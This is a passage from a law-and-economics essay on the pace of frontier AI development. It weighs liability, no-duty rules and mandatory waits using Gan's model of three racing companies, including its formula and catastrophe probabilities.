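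By contrast, Joshua Gans (2025) argues in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if people discover the harms mainly by using AI, they will find them sooner with faster adoption. This argument is stronger when society can reverse course. Which view is right depends on whether people learn about harms while waiting and whether mistakes are reversible. Lawsuits affect how much people learn, because plaintiffs' lawyers often uncover evidence about dangerous products. A no-duty rule would cut off some of that evidence and so weaken Gans's case for speed.

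### Races and rules on pace

Companies that are liable for the harm they cause may still rush to beat their rivals. In the release example, suppose a rival would win customers during the six-month wait, raising the company's cost of waiting from $120 million to $400 million. Under strict liability or negligence, the company would release the model at once, because paying $200 million in expected damages is cheaper. Yet the extra $280 million is mostly a transfer to the rival, like the sales one café loses to another in a power cut. If the rival's model is no more dangerous, society still gains from the wait.

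Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this race with three companies that start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and try to build AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each company chooses the share of its computing power, x, to use for making its models more capable. It uses another 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers. Its computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. Reaching the goal earlier improves a company's chance of winning the largest prize, but a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three had hoped to gain.

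With a constant research share x, the journey takes T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

A company that spends half of its computing power on research arrives in 18 months. Halving that share delays it only to about 22 months, because a slower company has more computing power in the later stages. Gan finds that racing companies take 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff. By the formula, that rule leaves less than 0.1% of computing power for this research, nearly halting it.

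In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the common rule. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research.

The companies race because each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and each wants to finish ahead of the others. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, competition accounts for 65% of the gap. These figures fall to 69% and 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

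Liability makes a company account for danger it would otherwise ignore, but it does not reduce the prize for finishing first. Judging by Gan's figures, liability alone would probably leave much of the race in place. It would do even less to prevent a catastrophe that destroyed the companies, since nobody could collect damages from them. Damages could still matter for smaller accidents during the race, which Gan does not model.

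Gan also finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. In late September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Even if every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the modeled chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

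Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a direct limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. The wait would apply to internal use, which customers and product liability restrain least. A no-duty rule for non-users would also remove most of the restraint that negligence law places on internal use.

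Gan's model gives a rough idea of what such a wait might achieve. Each month of safety research cuts the danger still ahead by about 8%. If all three companies paused for 60 to 90 days at the start of the race, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to between about 66% and 69%. Waiting again before each new generation would lower it further, although the latest model would remain in use during each wait. The estimate assumes that the companies continue their safety research while they wait.

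A mandatory wait does not require a plaintiff, a legal duty or a company rich enough to pay damages. But it delays safe models as long as dangerous ones, and someone has to decide which models count as much stronger. In his 2025 article, Weil argues that liability works better when experts disagree about the danger, because what a company pays depends on the harm it actually does. Both approaches are less effective against foreign competitors. A wait required by American law would not bind a foreign developer. The developer could still be liable for harm it did in America, but as Weil concedes, victims might be unable to collect if it had few assets there.

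Gan's common rule also leaves out benefits to customers and harm to the public. The best pace would be faster if the rule added only the benefits and slower if it added only the harm. Large external benefits can therefore be a reason to release earlier, which a no-duty rule would encourage.

In the release example with $60 million of public benefits, releasing the model now leaves society $30 million better off than waiting. Suppose the safeguards already fitted to the model cost $30 million, and without them the chance of the $10 billion loss would be 6% instead of 2%. If the developer owes no duty to non-users and everyone at risk is a non-user, damages give it no reason to keep the safeguards. Dropping them would save the company $30 million and add $400 million of expected harm. A negligence court that counted the public benefit would allow the early release but still require the safeguards.
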